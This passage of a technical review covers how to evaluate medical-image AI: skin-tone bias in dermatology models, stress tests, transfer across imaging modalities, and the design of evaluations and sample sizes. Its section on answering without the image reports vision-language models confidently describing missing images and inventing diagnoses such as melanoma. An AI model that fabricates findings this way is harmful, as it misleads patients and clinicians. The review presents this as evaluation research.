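Most studies of skin tone use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), based on how easily it burns or tans in the sun. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it wasn't designed as a general scale of skin tone. Researchers have also questioned how consistently people apply it.

Daneshjou and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images set because no public benchmark had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Its 656 photographs come from Stanford clinics between 2010 and 2020. For lesions on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for lesions on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in patients of the same sex and similar age. This reduces the chance that a difference in scores between the two groups comes from different diseases.

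| System | AUC in its original test | AUC on light skin | AUC on dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Low | Low |

On dark skin, DeepDerm's AUC of 0.50 was no better than chance, and it found about 11 of the 48 cancers. Performance also fell on light skin compared with the original tests, so skin tone was only part of the problem. Uncommon diseases and the selection of suspicious lesions for biopsy also made this set harder. The dermatologists were also less accurate on dark skin, with a sensitivity of 59% against 72% on light skin. Software trained on their opinions would learn from poorer labels for darker patients.

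When Daneshjou and colleagues trained DeepDerm further on these images, its AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin. The HAM10000 model reached 0.74 and 0.77, respectively. This closed the gap between light and dark skin, but the training and test images came from the same clinics, so the result doesn't show that the gap would stay closed elsewhere.

More recent results show that the problem persists, though not in every model. Tjiu and Lu pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. In MIDAS, however, ModelDerm was more accurate on types III to VI (78%) than on types I and II (59%). Its F1 scores, which are less sensitive to the share of benign lesions in each group, were closer, at 0.57 and 0.53. ModelDerm's training on white and Asian patients may have helped.

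*Skin-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language model for dermatology and reports its accuracy on part of Fitzpatrick17k for each skin type, from I to VI: 52.5%, 46.3%, 54.9%, 54.2%, 49.2% and 48.3%. Accuracy is lowest for type II, followed by the two darkest types. A single comparison of light and dark skin could hide the low accuracy for type II.

Researchers are only starting to give general chatbots the same scrutiny. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the 656 Stanford photographs. The prompt left out the patient's skin type, stated it correctly or stated it wrongly in one of two ways. Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT, and stating the skin type did not significantly improve accuracy. So if a model does worse on dark skin, telling it the patient's skin type is unlikely to fix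 the problem.

### Rotated and retaken photographs

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The networks matched dermatologists on standard tests. The researchers then rotated or flipped the test images or changed their brightness and contrast, none of which changes the diagnosis. These changes produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

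A separate experiment tested the effect of retaking the photograph, which was larger in one set. Dermatology clinics often take several pictures of a lesion in one visit. Among 79 lesions with more than one picture in a set from a veterans' hospital, 24 (30%) got inconsistent answers.

Most changes in the network's output were small, with a median change of 1.4 percentage points in the estimated probability of melanoma. In the veterans' set, the network called a lesion a melanoma if that probability exceeded 20.9%, so even a small change could reverse the answer for a lesion near the cut-off. The 6.5% to 22% is the share of lesions for which at least one of many altered versions changed the answer, so a single rotation would change it less often.

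Training on rotated images did not make the networks stable. Averaging the network's output over several altered copies of an image did not improve its AUC either. The network was also too confident. Its performance on the development data had suggested an accuracy of 90.7%, but its accuracy on the veterans' images was 77.2%.

These networks are now old, and the patients were mostly older and white. The experiment is more useful as a method than for its results, because anyone can repeat it on a current model without new patients or biopsies.

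### Which of these problems also appear in radiology

A good radiology test could have uncovered several of these problems, which are not specific to skin. RadM-Bench had already shown that a model's score on teaching cases can be a poor predictor of its score on hospital cases, and some chest X-ray models can answer without the image, much as LLaVA-Med relied on the request. Young and colleagues say their stress tests would also work in radiology, so a developer could use them there to find out that a model's answers change with image brightness.

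Studies of two large chest X-ray collections have repeatedly found differences between patient groups in models' sensitivity and missed disease, according to the review of algorithmic bias. These findings give developers a good reason to check for similar differences in skin photographs, but they can't show how much a model's performance would differ between light and dark skin, because pigment changes how a rash or mole looks in a photograph and hardly shows up on an X-ray.

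Radiology has a similar biopsy problem, since doctors biopsy suspicious lumps and usually leave harmless-looking ones alone. But RadLE's organisers deliberately chose cases with one clear diagnosis, so a developer who had worked only with such cases would have little warning that dermatologists often disagree about photographs of rashes.

Radiology tests cannot measure how much performance drops when a phone is held 30 cm away instead of 15 cm, or when a model moves between dermoscopy and ordinary photographs. A good radiology score also does not show which model to use for skin images, as M³LLM's weaker result on dermoscopy illustrates.

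## What carries over between image types: training methods and reliance on text

Some findings from one kind of medical image hold for others, so radiology results can be relevant to pathology or dermatology. Whether a finding holds depends partly on whether it concerns a training method, a trained model or a weakness. A training method carries over if developers can use it on new kinds of images and get a good model. A trained model carries over if it works on new kinds of images as it is, or after a little more training. A weakness carries over if it also appears with other kinds of images.

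### A training method: the Medical Segmentation Decathlon

Researchers used to design a separate program for each task that involved outlining an organ or tumour. A 2018 competition tested whether one method could handle many such tasks without human adjustment. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's ten tasks.

| Phase | Task | Modality | Training scans | Test scans |
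|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Brain tumour | MRI | 484 | 266 |
| Known | Heart | MRI | 20 | 10 |
| Known | Hippocampus | MRI | 263 | 131 |
| Known | Prostate | MRI | 32 | 16 |
| Known | Liver and its tumours | CT | 131 | 70 |
| Known | Lung tumours | CT | 64 | 32 |
| Known | Pancreas and its tumours | CT | 282 | 139 |
| Unseen | Colon cancer | CT | 126 | 64 |
| Unseen | Liver vessels and tumours | CT | 303 | 140 |
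| Unseen | Spleen | CT | 41 | 20 |

Teams developed their methods on the seven known tasks. They then received the three unseen tasks and could train on the new scans but not change the method, and they could submit results only once. Of the 180 teams that registered, 19 completed both phases.

The winner, nnU-Net, sets its image preparation, network layout and final clean-up steps automatically, based on each set of training scans. Its median Dice score was the highest in both phases, at 0.79 on the known tasks and 0.71 on the unseen ones. The second- and third-placed teams swapped places between phases. Across all 19 teams, the rankings in the two phases had a correlation of about 0.85, with exceptions such as a team that fell from fourth to tenth. Over the next two years, nnU-Net entered 53 more segmentation tasks, sometimes with small changes, and won 33 of them.

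A method's ranking carried over to the unseen tasks much better than its accuracy did. Among those tasks, nnU-Net scored 0.96 for the spleen and 0.56 for colon cancer, although both used CT. The spleen is large and easy to find, while experts often disagree about the edges of a colon tumour.

All ten tasks used CT or MRI. The three unseen tasks all used CT, as did three of the known tasks, so they tested new targets but not a new modality. Antonelli and colleagues state that their conclusions apply only to radiology, because the data did not cover dermatology, pathology or ophthalmology.

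There is some evidence that the underlying method works on other types of image. Most of the teams that described their methods built on U-Net, a network design first used on microscope images of cells, so the design had already moved from microscopy to radiology. However, each new task came with 41 to 303 labelled training scans. A pathology laboratory could reasonably start with nnU-Net based on the Decathlon results, but it would still need labelled slides to train the method and more to test the result.

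### A trained model

A trained model is a harder case because its abilities depend on the images it has already seen. In an early experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Flamingo-80B, a general vision-language model trained on web pages and ordinary pictures. They tested two tasks each in pathology, dermatology, ophthalmology and radiology, and in all four fields these classifiers beat ones built on CLIP, an older general model. On bowel tissue, the Flamingo classifier had an F1 score of 0.892, compared with 0.764 for CLIP and 0.877 for a model trained on pathology images.

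This shows that a general model's internal description of a picture can be useful for many kinds of medical image. It doesn't show that Flamingo could diagnose them unaided, because the classifiers learned from large labelled sets of the relevant images, including 100,000 tissue patches for the bowel task. It also doesn't show that skill at radiology carries over to other image types, since Flamingo had no special training in radiology.

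*Segment anything in medical images* (2024) presents MedSAM, a model that outlines whatever lies inside a box drawn by the user. Its developers started from SAM, a general outlining model, and trained it on more than 1.57 million medical images. They tested it on 60 external tasks, which used either new datasets or targets not in the training data. Specialist models had beaten SAM on familiar tasks but did not do so consistently on these. For the right kidney on one type of MRI, SAM scored 90.1% and the two specialist models 85.3% and 86.4%. MedSAM beat all three on several tasks and on some "unseen modalities".

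The examples given of unseen modalities are two kinds of abdominal MRI, which are submodalities in the sense used here. MedSAM's training data also included CT, X-ray, ultrasound, dermoscopy, endoscopy, pathology and eye images. Its success is therefore better evidence for the value of broad training than for transfer from radiology. The box also gives the model the location of the target, and finding that location is often the difficult part.

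*Generative AI and foundation models in medical image*, a 2025 review, concludes that good performance is hard to reach, even with further training, when a model's original training images differ greatly from the target images. It recommends starting from a model whose training data resemble the target. Khadka's result is consistent with this advice, as a model trained on CT lost about half its score on MRI.

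Zhang and colleagues found that general vision-language models beat pathology models at matching tissue across slides, and a general model had the highest average in MMBU. These recent results seem to contradict the review, but developers train general models on enormous collections that probably include published examples of most kinds of medical image. Skin photographs are unlikely to be as new to them as MRI was to Khadka's model. MedGemma, a medical model, was also trained on several kinds of medical image, and *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that it matched or beat larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 on medical image questions. When one model does well on both X-rays and skin photographs, the most likely reason is that its training covered both, and a good score on X-rays doesn't show whether it did.

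### A weakness: answering without the image

Vision-language models often answer questions about medical images correctly when the image is missing. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* (743 questions) and *JAMA* (1,141), with images that included radiology, dermatology and pathology. It also identified a subset of 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows accuracy with and without the image for five of the models.

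| Model | *NEJM* | *JAMA* | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

Answering correctly without the image isn't always a fault, because many questions include a patient's history, and a good doctor could sometimes work out the diagnosis from that alone. Clinicians rated the *JAMA* questions as mostly answerable from the text. The last column is stronger evidence of a fault, because the text of those questions should not help and guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored far below 20% because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when an image is missing.

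The answer options are part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The original options must therefore have contained clues. The models may have seen the published questions in training, or the right answer may stand out because the question's writer chose the wrong options to resemble it.

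Gu, Fu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers attribute such falls to learned links between familiar images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder. Still, 51.7% is well above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. The experiment shows that the models do use images, but unreliably.

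The accuracy figures pool all image types, so they can't show whether models rely on text more for skin photographs than for X-rays. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report some results by image type in *Mirage*. They first asked 200 questions about images without attaching them, covering 20 subjects inside and outside medicine. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing pathology slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The models did this less often in chat interfaces than through the API, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

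The team then told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. For all five, the model named a disease in most of its answers, and common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A skin photograph that failed to upload could therefore lead to a false cancer diagnosis, just as a missing X-ray could lead to a false report.

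To measure how much this affects test scores, Asadi and colleagues divided a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. They call the result the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Four models had average mirage scores between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks, three of them medical. The paper also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, so readers can compare results for microscope images with results for a mixed set of medical images.

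| Model | Microscopy (MicroVQA): with → without images | Mirage score | Mixed medical (MedXpertQA-MM): with → without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 71% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 71% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 47% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 49% |

Each model's mirage score is similar on the two benchmarks, so this weakness depended more on the model than on the kind of image. Gemini 3 Pro relied on text much less than the other two. On microscopy, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them.

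The mirage score also tends to be higher on benchmarks with fewer answer options, because guessing without the images succeeds more often. VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark among the six, consisted of 430 yes/no questions. A model that got 80% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 63%. With five options per question, its score would be 25%. A high mirage score on VQA-RAD is therefore weak evidence that models rely on text more in radiology.

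Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240 and MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514. Many of the removed questions may be good ones, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The remaining questions are hard for a model that relies on text, since all three models got them wrong without the image.

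With the images restored, the three models scored 15% to 23% on the remaining microscopy questions and 39% to 52% on the remaining mixed ones. Although the models kept similar shares of their accuracy without images, images helped them much less with the hard microscopy questions than with the hard mixed ones. Some of the microscopy questions require a hypothesis or the next experiment, which may be difficult even for a model that interprets the image perfectly.

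In a radiology-only study, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore possible without seeing an X-ray, but this result doesn't prove that the other models got their scores that way.

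*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests more directly whether models use the X-ray, by covering parts of it and checking whether the answers change. Models that used only text were about as accurate as many that received the image, but only models that actually used the image reached the level of radiologists. Without images, the models tested on MMBU's many image types did at most slightly better than guessing.

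Reliance on text probably carries over between image types because its cause doesn't depend on the kind of image. Vision-language models are usually built on language models, which are very good at predicting likely answers from words, and all benchmark questions contain words. Asadi and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for a right answer even if it ignores the image, though they did not test this directly. A pathology model's sensitivity to stain has a different kind of cause, which doesn't apply to X-rays because they aren't stained.

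### A limit on the error with new images

A theorem from machine learning helps to explain why some results carry over and others can't be relied on to do so. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that give yes/no answers and are trained on one kind of data and used on another. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, their result is:

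error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of data are, from 0 to 2. Developers can estimate d without any diagnoses by training a second classifier to tell which set an image came from. If that classifier can barely tell the sets apart, d is small. The last term, λ (lambda), is the error on the old data plus the error on the new data for the single model that makes this sum smallest.

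Suppose software makes errors on 5% of chest X-rays from one hospital and someone wants to use it at another. The second classifier puts 45% of the X-rays from each hospital in the wrong group, so d is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45), or 0.2. If the best single model would make errors on 2% of the X-rays at each hospital, λ is 4%. The error at the new hospital can then be at most 5% + 10% + 4%, or 19%. The actual error could be much lower, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

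If the new images are skin photographs, a very simple program can tell a grey X-ray from a colour photograph every time, so d is 2 and half of it is 100%. The theorem then shows only that the error is at most 100%, which is true of any software. The X-ray software might still work on skin, but its X-ray results don't guarantee that.

Even when d is small, λ can't be calculated without the correct answers for the new images. A developer might have thousands of labelled X-rays, a model that reads them well and 100 skin photographs without diagnoses. The model marks 30 of the photographs as cancer. If biopsies would find cancer in exactly those 30, the model has no errors on the photographs, and λ can't be larger than its small error on X-rays. If biopsies would instead find cancer in 30 other photographs, the model is wrong about 60 of the 100, and there may or may not be another model that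 does well on both kinds of image. The developer has the same data in both cases, and more X-ray labels would not distinguish them.

In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) call terms like λ "nonestimable" and show that most of the later limits they review also contain one. Researchers therefore usually have to assume that λ is small. This is reasonable for X-rays of the same disease from two hospitals, because a radiologist can read both the same way. It is much less safe for X-rays and tissue slides, which need different medical knowledge.

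A few labelled examples of the new images can help a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also considered training on a mixture of old and new data, with developers choosing how much weight to give errors on the new data. The contribution of ½d + λ shrinks as that weight rises, and at 80% only a fifth of it remains, although a small sample of new images adds uncertainty. The Moorfields system fits this pattern, as it needed few labelled scans to adapt to a new machine.

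The theorem is more useful for showing what developers need to know than for calculating today's models' error rates. It covers yes/no classifiers from a family of limited complexity, and the full formula gives very loose error limits for large neural networks. The paper's experiments used product opinions, not medical images.

### When one kind of image is enough

Failure on one type of image is enough to refute a claim about all medical images. If a company says its model reads any medical image as well as a specialist does, poor results on RadLE's CT, MRI and X-ray cases could disprove it, as long as they weren't due to unreadable answers or chance. A claim that a model is usually as good as a specialist is harder to refute, because it allows for exceptions and a test on X-rays can't show how common they are across all medical images.

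One modality is also enough to show that a failure exists. The language model trained on ReXVQA scored highly on an image benchmark without seeing the images, so a high score on a pathology or dermatology benchmark doesn't by itself prove that a model used the images. Researchers already have reason to check other kinds of images for this problem, but they need separate tests to measure how large it is in each.

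The same reasoning applies to successes. The Decathlon showed that one method can adapt to several organs and two types of scan without manual tuning. This would remain true even if the method failed on tissue slides, but it doesn't show that the method always works.

A model that passes a test on radiology images may still fail it on other types. For example, a model that declines to answer when an X-ray is missing may still invent a diagnosis for a missing skin photograph. Results can differ even between two sets of medical journal questions. Without images, o3 lost 2 points on the *JAMA* questions and 14 on the *NEJM* ones, so a team that had used only *JAMA* could have concluded that o3 hardly relied on the images.

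## Designing test coverage to match the claim

A radiology-only evaluation is enough for some claims and far too narrow for others, so developers should settle the claim before they choose the test images. Tariq, Lahiri and colleagues (2025), in *Restructuring of Categories and Implementation of Guidelines Essential for VLM Adoption*, propose reporting standards for vision-language models in healthcare. Their guiding principle is that every contribution a study claims needs a matching evaluation. Applying that principle to kinds of image gives a procedure with four steps:

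1. Write the claim in one sentence, as a user would read it.
2. List the modalities, tasks, patient groups, equipment and sites that the sentence implies.
3. Mark which combinations of these the tests have covered for this exact version of the model.
4. Test the remaining combinations, or narrow the sentence until it no longer implies them.

It helps to write the claim before choosing the test images, because a team that starts from the images it already has will tend to test on those and then describe the result in general terms. Combinations of image type and hospital matter because a model tested on X-rays from two hospitals and tissue slides from one has not been tested on slides from a second hospital. The exact model version matters too, because scores can differ between versions. D'Cunha and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol on both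 the public and private parts of MMBU's hard set.

### Three claims of rising breadth

The claim "detects pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays" covers one modality and one task. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The test patients should include older adults, people with other lung diseases, and people who already have a chest drain, because a model could learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The images should include some from portable bedside machines and come from at least two hospitals that supplied no training data. The claim doesn't require testing on tissue slides or even CT, so a radiology-only evaluation is appropriate. If the developer has no bedside images, it can collect some or narrow the claim to "on standing chest X-rays of adults".

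The claim that a model "reads radiology images" implies that it can handle X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear imaging, in children as well as adults. It also implies several tasks, such as naming a disease, recognising a normal scan and comparing a scan with an earlier one. RadLE and RadM-Bench both tested OpenAI's o3, but neither includes cases that used only ultrasound or nuclear imaging, and both have few that used only X-rays. The captioning test by Hong and colleagues included ultrasound, but it used two other models, so it doesn't show how well o3 reads ultrasound images. RadLE and RadM-Bench therefore support a claim about o3 on CT and MRI, with some support for X-ray.

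The claim that a model "interprets medical images" covers all eleven modalities in this reference's opening table. The next table applies the procedure to Qwen3-VL-8B, using only evidence from Multi-Med. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* gives no results by patient group, machine or hospital, so every row has those gaps.

| Modality | Qwen3-VL-8B in Multi-Med | Main gap | Next step |
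|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 77.08% of 192 questions | Everything except the chest | Add bones, abdomen and breast, or write "chest X-rays" |
| CT | 72.07% of 222 | Complete scans | Test whole scans from two hospitals |
| MRI | 82.05% of 195 | Complete scans | Test whole scans from two hospitals |
| Ultrasound | None | All of it | Test, or remove from the claim |
| Nuclear imaging | None | All of it | Test, or remove from the claim |
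| Whole-slide pathology | 69.07% of 194, on single pictures | The search of a slide; stains and scanners | Test whole slides from two laboratories |
| Clinical skin photographs | None | All of it | Test on phone and clinic photographs, light and dark skin |
| Dermoscopy | None | All of it | Test on lesions with biopsy results |
| Retinal photographs | None | All of it | Test on cameras from two makers |
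| OCT | None | All of it | Test on scanners from two makers |
| Endoscopy | None | All of it | Test on video, including normal examinations |

Multi-Med covers four of the eleven, and none of them fully. It also has only 250 questions, out of 1,000, that test image reading alone. Qwen3-VL-8B got 62.8% of those right. Only 45 of them are on CT, so the model's accuracy at reading CT is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

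MMBU could fill many of the gaps, since it includes far more kinds of image and D'Cunha and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on it. The model scored 0.321 on closed whole-image questions, where guessing would score 0.199. That is too low to support a general claim to interpret medical images, so the developer should narrow the claim. If the product is a chatbot, its users also need to be told about the narrower claim, because they can upload any picture. One way to tell them is to have the software decline image types that nobody has tested.

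### More radiology images don't predict the next modality

A developer with good radiology results might hope to avoid the other tests by collecting more radiology images. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores make it possible to estimate how much that would help. Suppose its three radiology scores are the only evidence, and the developer wants to predict its score on a modality it has not tried. A standard formula is

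95% prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of modalities tested and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when s is estimated from few scores. The 1 under the square root accounts for how far the new modality may lie from the average, and 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the average.

| | CT, MRI and chest X-ray | With ECG (64.46) and pathology (69.07) added |
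|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 77.07 | 72.95 |
| Standard deviation, s | 4.99 | 6.85 |
| t | 4.303 | 2.776 |
| √(1 + 1/k) | 1.155 | 1.095 |
| Half-width (the product of the last three) | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| 95% prediction interval | 52.3 to 101.9 | 52.1 to 93.8 |

The first interval extends past 100, the maximum score, because the formula treats scores as unbounded. The lower end is more informative. Three radiology scores between 72 and 82 are compatible with a score of about 52 on the next modality. Adding ECG and pathology increased the spread of the scores but also made the estimate of that spread more precise, so the lower end hardly moved.

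A confidence interval computed from radiology questions alone doesn't show how well a model handles other medical images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 468 of the 609 radiology questions correctly, or 76.8%, with a 95% interval of about 73.5% to 80.2%. Ten times as many radiology questions would shrink that interval to about one point either way, but it would still describe only the average score on the three kinds of radiology image tested. The model's scores on pathology and ECG both fell below the interval.

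This is because s reflects both real differences between modalities and sampling noise, since about 200 questions per modality give only a rough score. With five modalities, s² is 46.9 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for about 9.7 of that, calculated as the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions across the five. The remaining 37.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.1 points between modalities. The next table uses that figure to show how wide the prediction interval would be with different amounts of testing.

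| Modalities tested | About 200 questions on each | Unlimited questions on each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±34.0 | ±30.3 |
| 5 | ±20.8 | ±18.6 |
| 10 | ±16.3 | ±14.5 |
| 20 | ±14.7 | ±13.1 |
| Unlimited | ±13.4 | ±12.0 |

Adding questions reduces only the sampling noise. Adding modalities helps more at first, because it improves the estimates of the average and the spread. Even with unlimited questions and modalities, the interval for a new modality would still be about ±12 points (1.96 × 6.1), because that modality can differ from the average as much as modalities usually do. Getting a narrower interval requires testing the new modality itself. If the model scored 70% on 200 questions about it, the 95% interval would be about ±6 points, narrower than any in the table.

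The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the tested modalities are a random sample of all medical modalities. The sample isn't random, because benchmark makers choose modalities with plenty of public images, and models have probably trained more on those modalities too. The true range for an unusual modality could therefore extend lower. The questions also differ between modalities, so some of the 6.1 points comes from harder questions rather than harder images. A spread estimated from five scores is very uncertain. These problems don't justify forecasting from radiology alone, since the three radiology scores give an even vaguer estimate.

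### How many cases each combination needs

The number of cases depends on how precise the result has to be. For sensitivity, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin and n is the number of people who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, which rounds up to 139. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises it to 554.

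A developer who narrows the claim "interprets medical images" to eight named modalities, and tests one disease in each at two hospitals, has 16 combinations. At 139 positive cases per combination, the developer needs 2,224. The next table shows the number of cases needed for each of the three claims if each modality has one disease, two patient groups, two types of machine and two hospitals.

| Claim | Modalities | Combinations | Positive cases |
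|---|---|---|---|
| Detects pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays | 1 | 8 | 1,112 |
| Reads radiology images | 5 | 40 | 5,560 |
| Interprets medical images | 11 | 88 | 12,232 |

One disease per modality is too few for the two broader claims, so their totals are minimums. Measuring specificity requires another 139 people without the disease per combination if specificity is also about 90%. Positive cases can be harder to find. If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital would have to include about 2,780 consecutive patients to get 139 positives. Selecting known cases is faster, but it changes the case mix, as in the neck fracture study.

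Tariq and colleagues write that traditional sample-size calculation does not apply to vision-language models, and recommend pilot experiments and gradual refinement instead. That is reasonable advice for deciding how much training data a model needs, but it doesn't affect the calculation here, which only counts right and wrong answers and works the same way for a neural network, a simple rule or a doctor.

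### Why hospitals and modalities have to vary together

A smaller plan would test all eight modalities at one hospital and retest one of them at a second hospital to see how much performance drops. That needs nine combinations of modality and hospital instead of 16, with 1,251 positive cases across the nine. It works only if changing hospitals has about the same effect on every modality.

*BenchMD* (Wantlin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that varies both the modality and the place the data came from. It has 19 public datasets in seven modalities: ECG, EEG (electrical traces of brain activity), chest X-ray, mammography, dermoscopy, retinal photographs and low-dose CT of the lungs. In each modality, the researchers trained models on one dataset and then tested them, without further training, on one to three datasets from other places. For retinal photographs, for example, they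 trained on images from France and tested on images from India and Japan.

The researchers compared five ways of preparing a network. Three used self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. The fourth started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which was possible only for flat images, and the fifth had no prior training. The researchers also varied the number of labelled examples from eight per diagnosis to the full training set. No method did well on all seven modalities. Filling in hidden parts was among the best methods on EEG but poor on ECG, although both are electrical traces.

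The effect of changing hospitals was no more consistent. For ECG, EEG and mammography, with all the training labels, the technique that did best on the original data also did best on the outside data, so a developer could have chosen it without data from a second hospital. For lung CT, the technique that won most of the tests on the original data came last in every test on the outside data. For dermoscopy, networks trained from scratch with at least 64 labelled examples per diagnosis were nearly perfect on the original images but never came first on outside images. A team that checked for a hospital effect only on mammograms would have missed the reversal on CT.

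BenchMD can't show which difference between the datasets caused a drop in performance. Its dermoscopy networks were trained on Spanish images, and one of the outside sets consists of Brazilian smartphone photographs, so the country, the patients and the submodality all changed at once. The outside mammograms were scans of American films from 1988 to 1999, while the training images were recent digital ones from Vietnam. The main comparison also averages the scores on the outside datasets, which can hide a failure on one of them. The chest X-ray part covers five findings but not pneumothorax, so even this broad benchmark would not support the narrowest of the three claims. Wantlin and colleagues recommend further testing at each site before anyone uses a model on patients.

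### When full coverage costs too much

Few developers, and hardly any academic groups, could afford to test on 12,232 positive cases. That is a good reason to narrow the claim, for example by leaving out endoscopy if the developer can't test it, but a weaker reason to keep the broad claim and test less.

Testing in two rounds can reduce the number of cases needed. With a margin of 10 points instead of 5 in the first round, each combination needs only 35 positive cases, so the 16 combinations need 560. The developer can then test 139 new cases for each combination whose result is doubtful or whose errors would do the most harm. The second round has to use new cases because some combinations will have done badly in the first round by chance, and reusing those cases would tend to make them look worse than they are.

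Very large failures show up in even smaller samples. The Moorfields-DeepMind system's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6% when its developers switched to a different eye scanner. If they had first tested 20 scans from the new machine and agreed to investigate five or more errors, the chance of triggering an investigation would have been about 99% at the higher error rate and under 1% at the lower one. But even with no errors in 20 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. A small pilot is therefore a good way to detect a collapse in performance, but it is poor evidence that a model matches a specialist.

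The developer can choose which types of image get the larger tests by risk, which depends only partly on how often people use each type. Suppose staff at a clinic show a general model 5,000 photographs of rashes a year, five of them from patients with a dangerous condition, and 400 photographs of moles, 20 of which are melanomas. If the model's sensitivity could be from 60% to 95% for both, it would miss up to two dangerous rashes and between one and eight melanomas a year. Moles should therefore get a larger test first, although there are far fewer photographs of them.

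Choosing what to test by risk relies on guessing how the model will perform where nobody has tested it. A developer can check its guesses by also testing some low-priority combinations picked at random. If ten of them all pass, as many as a quarter of the other low-priority combinations could still fail, but the developer now has an upper limit on how often its guesses are wrong. Random selection also comes closer to meeting the assumption behind the prediction interval.

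### Reporting the results

A broad test is of little use if the report gives only one number. *Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,653 questions on 12 imaging modalities and 11 organ systems, but its main results table gives scores for seven kinds of reasoning and none for each modality. A dermatologist can't tell from that table whether GPT-5, the best of the 18 models, performs well on skin images. D'Cunha and colleagues recommend reporting each modality separately, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that those overseeing these systems should look at how performance is distributed, because overall accuracy can hide failures in particular groups of patients.

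The worst result should be reported beside the average. For Qwen3-VL-8B on Multi-Med, that would read "72.9% overall, 64.5% on ECG, the lowest of five image types". The worst result also needs its own confidence interval and number of cases, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true sensitivity were exactly 90% in all 16 combinations, with 139 positive cases in each, the lowest measured figure would typically be about 85% or 86%, so a result of 70% would point to a real weakness.

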